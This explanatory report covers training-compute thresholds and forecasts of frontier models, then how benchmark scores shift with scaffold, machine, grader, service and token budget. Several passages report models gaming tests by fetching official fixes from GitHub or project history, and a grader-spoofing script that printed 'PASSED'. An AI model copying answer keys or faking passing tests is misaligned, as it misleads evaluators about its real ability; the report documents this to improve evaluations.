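The hardware limit relies on outsiders knowing how much compute a strong model needs, and they were wrong about Anthropic. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put it about 100 times below the leading models, which would mean that they took roughly 10^27 FLOP. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models had taken less than 10^26.

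In early 2025 Anthropic had already told Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). At $1.95 per H100-hour, $30 million would have bought about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger, so outsiders had some reason to expect it to pass 10^26 FLOP soon.

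backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the December figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. However, the figure applies only to "most" models, which are not named. Vladimir Nesov, a forum member who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, replied that Fable and Mythos could still be above 10^26. He halved his own guess of the computing power used for the Claude Opus 4 series, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000.

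Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms, which he says have contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. According to 凤凰网, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any one model, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

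The table shows how strongly the hardware limit depends on this number. The last column uses the 9.9 million chips outside the five leading users, without subtracting any used for other work.

| Compute for one model | Chip-days | Time on 30,000 H100s | Most runs in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 29 million | 965 days | 125 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 96 days | 1,250 |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 870,000 | 29 days | 4,200 |
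| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 10 days | 12,500 |

Someone with Sacks's view of the frontier would have set the limit at 125. Anthropic's disclosure raises it at least tenfold without adding any chips. The number of possible frontier developers does not rise tenfold with it, because a company needs Anthropic's methods to get Anthropic's results from so little compute, and it needs many more chips for the experiments that produce those methods. The disclosure mainly shows that a shortage of chips is weaker evidence against a hidden developer than it seemed.

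Methods also spread and improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched with 1.7 × 10^25 next year, and the same chips could train six times as many such models. backslashN worries that this undermines proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since a secret project might soon be able to train a dangerous model with too few chips to attract attention. Nesov is less alarmed. He guesses that even a developer with the newest methods would need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.

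Overestimates can also distort the list of known developers. If every figure on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list were twice the true value, correcting them would shorten the list from 12 developers to 8, the same effect as doubling the threshold. An error that large across the whole list is unlikely, since Anthropic was talking only about its own models.

### Forecasts of how many large models there will be

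Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 predict a steep rise in the number of models above the legal thresholds. One of them, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It assumes that total training compute keeps growing and that developers keep dividing it between large and small models much as they have in the past. Under those assumptions, each year adds more models above a fixed threshold than the year before. A threshold that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would instead catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

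Epoch AI forecasts that more than 200 models will have been trained with over 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030. It first projects the largest training run of each year from investment, the price of computing and the length of the run. It then projects the number of notable models each year and randomly assigns each one an amount of training compute, based on how far other models have historically fallen below the largest. The forecast is the number of these simulated models above 10^26 FLOP. Because the result depends heavily on future investment, Epoch AI ran three scenarios.

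| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Total above 10^26 by start of 2027 | Total above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030 and the number of notable models grows by 18% a year. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off once companies finish the clusters already under construction. Epoch AI originally assumed higher spending in the other two scenarios, but lowered it after finding that the projected training runs would need an unreasonable amount of electricity.

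Both forecasts count models, so estimating the number of developers requires an assumption about how many models each has. The mid-2025 list has 33 models from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. At that ratio, Kumar and Manning's range would mean 37 to 111 developers with models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028. The true number will probably be lower, because companies already on the list keep releasing models, which raises the ratio. If the ratio doubled, the range would be about 19 to 56 developers.

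Like its list, Epoch AI's forecast covers only models that the public knows about and that Epoch AI would consider notable, so it predicts the length of a future list rather than the number of models that will exist. The number of notable models in the database has fallen slightly since 2021, and the aggressive scenario allows for some delay by attributing the whole fall to models that had not yet come to light.

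Anthropic's disclosure is a bigger problem for both forecasts, because they rely on growth in training compute. If other developers can also reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, the number of strong models could rise much faster than the number above that threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already advised regulators to update their thresholds as the technology changed and to use other measures alongside them.

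## What a published benchmark score depends on

Most comparisons of companies' language models rely on benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*, for example, reports that the model scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Such a score depends on which version of the model people choose to test, how they word the prompt, and which software and machine, tasks, grader and servers they use. Changing one of these can move a score by more than the gap between two leading companies' scores.

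SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real bug reports on 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, then edits the code. The task counts as solved only if the edited code passes a set of automated tests. The benchmark no longer separates the best models. On September 1, 2026, the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Vals AI, a testing firm, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark. It is still a good benchmark for studying test conditions, because several evaluators have described in detail how they ran it.

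### The version of the model

One product name can cover several models, and the measured difference between them can depend on the scaffold used in the test. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the OpenCode scaffold, the old model solved 19 tasks and the new one solved 27 in each of two runs. In mini-SWE-agent, the old model solved 22, while the new one solved 21 in the first run and 20 in the second.

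Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, turning reasoning off lowered the score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it by 2 to 3 points in the other two scaffolds that Liu and Han tried. Eleven points is only five tasks out of 45, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Still, anyone publishing a score should report the reasoning setting and the limit on how many tokens the model could use, along with the model's name.

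### Prompt and sampling settings

GPQA Diamond, the set of four-option science questions, has fixed questions and answers, so an evaluator mainly chooses the instructions around them and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature *T*, the model picks a token with a probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), where *p* is the token's probability at temperature 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 at temperature 1, the first is twice as likely as the second at that temperature and four times as likely at 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability that the model picks the most probable token approaches 1.

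Evaluators can run even the same benchmark differently. In a study of why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI compared four public programs that run GPQA Diamond. Each worded the instructions differently. Two set the temperature to 0.5 by default, one to 0 and one to 1. Epoch AI then tried various prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and got average scores from 74% to 80%.

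A six-point difference on a benchmark of 198 questions is about 12 questions. It was not statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same program varied by about as much. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think the prompt matters much for a modern reasoning model on a simple test, although it could have missed an effect of a few points.

Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI believes the settings caused the gap, but it couldn't tell which ones because evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature. Older models were more sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

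A company can also change its own model's score by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. OpenAI updated o3's scores on two benchmarks to reflect such a change, according to a note in *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*.

### The scaffold

The scaffold supplies tools and controls how much of its earlier work a model can still see and when it must stop. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. It concluded that the scaffold affected performance more than any other choice in setting up the test.

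Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold (which they call the harness) often matters more than the model on long tasks, at least among models of similar strength. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a common scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. Zhang and colleagues also cite a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another.

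Many such comparisons use only one run of each combination, so nobody can tell how much of the gap would have appeared from repeating the same test. To measure this, Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%.

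Liu and Han also ran four of the models on a larger set of 445 tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds, the results ruled out a true gap of more than 5 points. Qwen3.8-27B was an exception. It scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because of how OpenCode handled responses that were cut off. All three scaffolds limit the length of a single response. When Claude Code cut a response off, it prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 attempts in OpenCode that ended with a cut-off response, 33 failed.

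Other recent work also finds that the model usually matters more than the scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Dan, Da and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of model accounted for 2.7% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold for 0.3%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks and from chance. But two of the models solved more than 95% of the tasks, so a better scaffold could not have helped them much. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers several benchmarks and reports that scores varied 5.2 times as much across eight models as across four scaffolds. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests models on AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order in all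 three set-ups.

Part of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues probably comes from chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by 27 points on τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks. But the experiment had only 15 tasks, so 27 points was a difference of four tasks, and another model's score changed by two tasks when the same test was repeated. Some scaffolds also score poorly because the evaluator connected them poorly to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite one that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

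The scaffold can still have a large effect on a strong model's score. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of office work in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, while GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested whether better models are generally less sensitive to the scaffold. Across ten models, the better ones varied less between scaffolds on one measure of success, but not on the share of tasks that earned full credit.

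### One common scaffold, or each company's best?

An evaluator can put every model in the same scaffold, as Vals AI did with mini-SWE-agent, or run each in the best product available for it. The first method is better for comparing models because it removes differences in the surrounding software. The second gives a better idea of what a customer can get, but a company can raise its score by tuning its scaffold to the benchmark without making the product better at other work.

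Even a common scaffold may favour one company's models. In the *PolyWorkBench* results, Claude Opus 4.8 beats GLM-5.1 by about 14 points when both use Claude Code but loses by about 8 when both use Codex. Two evaluators who chose different common scaffolds could therefore publish opposite rankings.

Mixing the two methods creates a different problem, because a model's rank can depend on which scaffold it ran in. In the main results for SWE-Bench Pro V2, most Claude and GPT models ran in their developers' own scaffolds, while the open-weight models ran in mini-SWE-agent. Inkling came tenth out of eleven with 89.9%, but its score of 84.1% in another scaffold, Pi, would have put it last. Dan and colleagues label each result with the model, its reasoning setting and its scaffold, so readers can at least see which scaffold each model used.

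Zhang and colleagues accept a common scaffold if the evaluator discloses it. As an alternative, they suggest running every model in several scaffolds and reporting how much each choice matters. This is the most informative method, but running seven models in three scaffolds, twice each, would take 42 full runs.

Running every model in the same simple scaffold seems good enough for most coding comparisons. In Liu and Han's study, average scores for four models on the larger task set differed by only 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, even though mini-SWE-agent gives the model just one tool. Individual models may differ by more, so a close result should be repeated in a second scaffold. There is less evidence outside coding, and the *PolyWorkBench* results are a reason for more caution there.

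### The machine and its internet connection

A model that writes and runs programs needs a computer to work on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on how much that computer affects the model's score. Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands, didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the test machines.

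The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had guaranteed each task that amount but shut the task down if it reached it, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that was going well. The official leaderboard's system allowed such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. It kept the Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks the same. The table gives the results for three of the configurations.

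| Resources allowed | Attempts lost to machine faults | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes, and most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, the extra resources also made the benchmark easier. The crash rate fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole increase. With more memory, the model could install large software packages or run demanding tests that the limits had ruled out. In one statistics task, some models first installed a standard set of data-science tools and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from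 scratch and needed much less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. It advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points on this kind of benchmark until they know that the models were tested on matching machines. Anthropic used its own models in the experiment and hasn't tested others rigorously.

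An internet connection can affect a score much more than memory, because the answers to many coding tasks are online. When Dan and colleagues left the connection open, a frontier model copied the official solutions to 351 SWE-Bench Pro tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Losing the other 114 would lower a score on the full set of 731 tasks by about 16 percentage points. Liu and Han discarded their early runs after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix in 71% of their attempts.

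### The tasks included

Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks that don't run properly on their machines. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI ran a fixed set of 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Suppose a model solved 330 of them, which would be close to the 69.1% that OpenAI reported for o3. Its published score would be:

330 / 477 = 69.2%

If it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full benchmark would be:

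330 / 500 = 66.0%

If it would have solved them all, the score would be:

(330 + 23) / 500 = 70.6%

If a model solves *k* of the *n* tasks it attempts on a benchmark with *N* tasks, its score on all *N* tasks is between *k*/*N* and (*k* + *N* − *n*)/*N*. The range here is 4.6 points wide because the 23 omitted tasks are 4.6% of the 500. Leaving them out could have raised the published score by up to 3.2 points or lowered it by up to 1.4.

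According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* announcement, the model's score of 54.6% would fall to 52.1% if the 23 omitted tasks counted as failures. GPT-5's score of 74.9% also leaves out 23 tasks. On the full set, it would score about 71.5% if it failed all 23 and about 76% if it solved them all. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models.

According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI excludes 16 of the benchmark's tasks, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points. The true effect is probably much smaller. In other testers' runs, models have solved at least 11 of the 16, and when Epoch AI removed all 16 from an existing result for GPT-5 Mini, the score moved only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

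A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. In February 2026 Epoch AI improved the scaffold, test machines and token limits it used for SWE-bench Verified, and the models it retested scored significantly higher. Comparing an old model's score from before the change with a new model's score from after it would mistake the effect of these improvements for progress in AI.

### The grader

A grader can reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of these tasks (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

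Yet the best models now score around 97%. A flawed test may reject only some correct solutions, such as those that name a function differently, so a model can still pass by writing a solution that matches the test. It is more likely to do that if it saw the real fix in training, and such exposure was OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark.

Dan and colleagues found similar faults when they reviewed SWE-Bench Pro. They repaired 391 of its 731 tasks and removed 89. In one task, the model had to list the applications on a Mac. The test accepted "Sample" but rejected "Sample.app", although the instructions didn't include a requirement to drop ".app". None of the five systems they tried had solved this task before the repair, but all five solved it afterwards. Scores on the old and new versions of the benchmark therefore can't be compared.

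Bad work can also get a passing grade. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests on the same machine the model had just used. Dan and colleagues wrote a script that fixed nothing and only replaced the machine's Python program with one that printed "PASSED". The script got full marks. They now copy the model's changes to a clean machine before grading them.

Some benchmarks use a second language model as the grader or as part of the task. In τ-bench, a second model plays the customer. OpenAI found that this simulated customer made more mistakes in the retail tasks, so it also published results with GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o as the customer. Two companies can therefore test their models on the same τ-bench task with simulated customers of different quality.

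### The service that runs the model

Finally, a score can depend on which interface the evaluator uses to send questions to the model. Developers of closed models usually offer more than one. OpenAI, cited by Epoch AI, reports up to 3% better performance on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface than with the older one that many evaluators use. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a gap of 23 points on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

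Many companies can run the same open-weight model. Epoch AI ran several such models four times each on GPQA Diamond, changing only the company, and every model's score varied between companies. Some services refused requests because they were too busy, and others returned empty or incomplete answers. Several cut responses off before the limit they advertised. The reasoning setting was lost on the way to one service, so gpt-oss scored the same at low, medium and high. New models fared worse than established ones, which is a problem because people most want scores in the first days after a release.

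Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. A model that can answer 80% of the questions scores 72% if it loses a tenth of its requests this way. The problem affects Epoch AI's published benchmark results less, because it normally makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score. Readers of somebody else's result may not know how failed requests were handled.

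### How often the conditions are missing

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this information evaluators publish. Its June 2026 audit covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations, and groups the results by combination of model, benchmark and metric (such as accuracy).

To repeat a simple test, an evaluator needs to know at least the temperature and the maximum number of tokens in an answer. For a test with many steps, the evaluator also needs the scaffold, the plan for the evaluation and its limits. Of the 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one of the required settings. Where developers and outsiders had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

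Those figures describe a database, and a company may have disclosed a setting in a footnote that the database omits, as OpenAI did with its 477 tasks. But a reader who compares models through databases and leaderboards usually won't see that setting either.

The audit also shows that scores are rarely checked. Only one party had published a result for 98.2% of pairs of a model and a benchmark. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these (51.9%), their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's scale, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

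The 51.9% may be too high. Reuel and colleagues matched names automatically, and in a check of 200 benchmark names their program got only 77.4% right, so it may have grouped results from different tests. In one of their examples, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. The 5-point rule also doesn't account for chance, which can move a score by that much on a small benchmark.

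### Why developers' own scores can still be accurate

Epoch AI found little sign that developers publish flattering scores on GPQA Diamond, although they have an obvious reason to do so. For each of eight developers, Epoch AI compared its own result for the best model it had tested with the published one.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
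| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed. The developer's figure is higher in six of the other seven rows. That could be luck, or developers may have a slight advantage from knowing which settings suit their models. A published score had to be about 4 to 6 points too high before the difference became significant, so the test couldn't have detected a small exaggeration, but large ones are unlikely for these models.

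More than half of the audit's groups broke the 5-point rule, but no row in the table would break it. Both findings can be true because they cover very different comparisons. GPQA Diamond is a short multiple-choice test with no scaffold, no work machine and a simple grader, and Epoch AI knew exactly which model it was testing and ran the test carefully. The audit covers hundreds of benchmarks, many organisations and many ways of running a test, and it sometimes matched the wrong results. Even when a developer reports its score honestly, an outsider with a different set-up can get a different score.

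The results also depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI included only one from each company, so the table lists Claude Opus 4.1 for Anthropic and omits the 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same benchmark. It is therefore reasonable to trust a developer's GPQA score to within a few points, but not to assume that a coding score from the same announcement is as reliable.

### Deciding whether two scores are comparable

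Scores from different set-ups can still show which model is better if the gap is large enough. GPT-5's 74.9% could rise to about 76% if the missing tasks were included, and perhaps to 87% with the largest scaffold effect that Epoch AI measured for GPT-5. Vals AI reported 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, which is still much higher, so Opus 5 is almost certainly better at these tasks. A tiny gap isn't meaningful even when the conditions match. Vals AI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same scaffold, but their scores differ by only 0.2 points, or one task in 500.

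Before putting two scores side by side, a reader should check the following.

1. **Benchmark:** Both scores should come from the same version. If either evaluator left out tasks, calculate the lowest and highest possible scores on the full set.
2. **Model:** Look for the exact version, with its date if it has one, and the reasoning setting and token limit. If a source gives only a family name, such as Llama 3.2, find out which model it tested.
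3. **Prompt and temperature:** These matter most for older models and for tests with strict answer formats.
4. **Scaffold:** Either both models used the same one, or each used its developer's best. In the second case, the result compares products as well as models.
5. **Machine:** Compare the memory, the time limit and especially the internet access. If the machines are unknown, don't rely on a lead of less than 3 points in tasks where the model runs programs.
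6. **Grader:** Check that both evaluators used the same tests, or the same second model as judge or simulated user.
7. **Service:** Find out who ran the model and whether failed requests counted as wrong answers.
8. **Repeats:** See whether anyone ran the same set-up twice, and how far the score moved. A result from a second organisation is better still.

If one of these conditions differs or is unknown, comparing two scores is safe only when the gap between them is clearly larger than the effect that condition could have had. If nobody has measured that effect for a similar model and benchmark, the scores can be quoted separately but aren't a sound basis for ranking the models.

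## Matching the computing budget at test time

Most models solve more of a benchmark if they can use more tokens, try again after a failure or find out whether an answer was right. Two companies may use very different amounts of test-time compute to get their scores, even if the scaffold, tasks and grader all match. Anyone comparing the models has to decide what to hold equal, and that choice can reverse which one ranks higher.

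### Scores as a curve

A tester can record how many tokens a model had used on each task when it first gave a correct answer. The model's curve is the share of tasks it has solved by the time it has used *t* tokens on each:

score(*t*) = (tasks solved within *t* tokens) / (all tasks)

Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks within 100,000 tokens, three more within 1 million and one more within 10 million, and never solves the other two. Its score is 40%, 70% or 80%, depending on which token limit the tester sets.

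Scores rise with the token budget partly because long tasks need more tokens. According to *More compute, more capability*, a study of cybersecurity and software tasks by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. Lowering the budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

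A curve defined this way can never fall, because a later mistake doesn't cancel an earlier correct answer. But a user who receives only the final answer may get a worse one with a larger budget. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with a new run for each budget, in which the model had to keep working until it had used the whole budget. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, partly because models lost earlier correct answers.

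OpenAI offers five levels of reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra, from low to max. On Artificial Analysis's index, the model used 10.3 million output tokens at low and 54.3 million at max. At $50 per million, those tokens cost $515 and $2,715, excluding input.

More effort usually helps, but not on every task. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at each of their effort settings. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to the next setting, xhigh, it solved five new Terminal-Bench tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. The drop is weak evidence that xhigh is worse, because they ran each task only once per setting, and a separate check with four runs found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them.

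A higher effort setting can also raise a model's score by helping it find the answer key. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. Its xhigh score fell from 77.3% to 59.1% when Sun and colleagues removed the project history and restricted internet access.

### The AI Security Institute's experiment

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of models' performance the usual computing budgets miss. The main experiment tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. These were Terminal-Bench 2.0; SWE-Bench Pro; FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems; Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields; and HealthBench, which scores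 medical answers against doctors' criteria. Existing AISI data on two cybersecurity tests brought the totals to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

All six models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When the text of a run grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the model could continue.

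A model made ten runs at each task and could submit up to 999 answers in each run. Five runs gave no feedback beyond confirming that an answer had been received. The other five gave feedback on whether each answer was right, and ended once the model submitted a fully correct one. A run also ended if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. The cybersecurity tests used a similar procedure, but all runs gave feedback and the budgets were up to 100 million tokens.

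The table shows the average gain from raising the budget beyond the top of its usual range, with both feedback conditions combined.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
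| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The budget still matters on the two software benchmarks, even though the gains there are small. Some testers stop far below the figures in the table, at about 0.9 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and 0.5 million on SWE-Bench Pro. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so most of the improvement comes before the top of the usual range. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

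Submitting more than one answer raised scores on every benchmark in the main experiment, with gains that ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions from that test because a model that is told whether each guess is right can try the options one by one.

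These gains count any correct answer in a run, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

Ten short runs can solve more tasks than one long run with the same total budget, if a task counts as solved when any run succeeds. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs solved 60.6% of tasks and the long run solved 41.7%. The difference on FrontierMath was much smaller, 65.3% against 62.5%, and three of the newer models did better there with one long run. Splitting the budget helps only if each run still has enough tokens to make progress.

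Newer models generally scored higher at the largest budgets, though there was almost no gain on HealthBench. Small budgets can therefore hide progress. AISI estimates how long people would take to do the cybersecurity tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, this estimate rises from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

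The experiment is of limited use for comparing companies. All 12 models came from Anthropic or OpenAI, and none was newer than April 2026. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so each problem was worth 8.3 points and the average gain was equivalent to less than one and a half problems. The other benchmarks in the main experiment had 86 to 100 tasks each. Some of the actual scores are out of date, since OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A different scaffold might also have made better use of the extra tokens.

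### Two models whose curves cross

The following scores are invented. Model A does well quickly and then improves little, while model B needs more tokens but goes further.

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 million | 55% | 48% |
| 10 million | 60% | 70% |
| 100 million | 62% | 74% |

A leads B by 7 points at a budget of 1 million tokens but trails it by 10 points at 10 million. If both scores change linearly with the logarithm of the budget between those points, they are equal at about 2.6 million tokens.

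Now suppose A costs $1 per million tokens and takes 30 minutes to process them, while B costs $10 and takes 3 minutes. The models' ranking then depends on what the tester holds equal, such as money or time, as well as on the size of the budget.

| What is equal | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens per task | 55% | 48% | A by 7 |
| $10 per task | 60%, with 10 million tokens | 48%, with 1 million | A by 12 |
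| 30 minutes per task | 55%, with 1 million tokens | 70%, with 10 million | B by 15 |
| Nothing; each model's best result | 62% | 74% | B by 12 |

Curves from real tests can cross too. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared two ways of running Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, making several independent attempts solved 80% of the tasks, and a loop that gave the model feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop led by 93% to 78%. Both curves came from the same model, so a tester who used a different method for each company's model could mistake a difference between methods for a difference between models.

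### Why tokens are not equal units

Equal token budgets are easy to set, but companies divide text into tokens differently. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that the same prompts came to about twice as many tokens for Qwen-3.5-9B as for OpenAI's GPT models. The count can also differ between models from the same company. Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4.7 could turn the same text into up to about 1.35 times as many tokens as before.

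The amount of computing needed per token also differs between models, roughly in proportion to their active weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active weights and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can use as few as 8 billion, so Flash could process about six tokens with the computing Pro needs for one. Outsiders can't adjust for this difference in most closed models because the developers keep their size secret.

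Some limits count only the tokens a model writes, while others also count those it reads. In a task with many steps, the model rereads much of its earlier work at each step, so the two totals can differ greatly. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning turned off as at low effort, on tasks it solved at every setting. With reasoning off, it took about four times as many steps and reread far more text.

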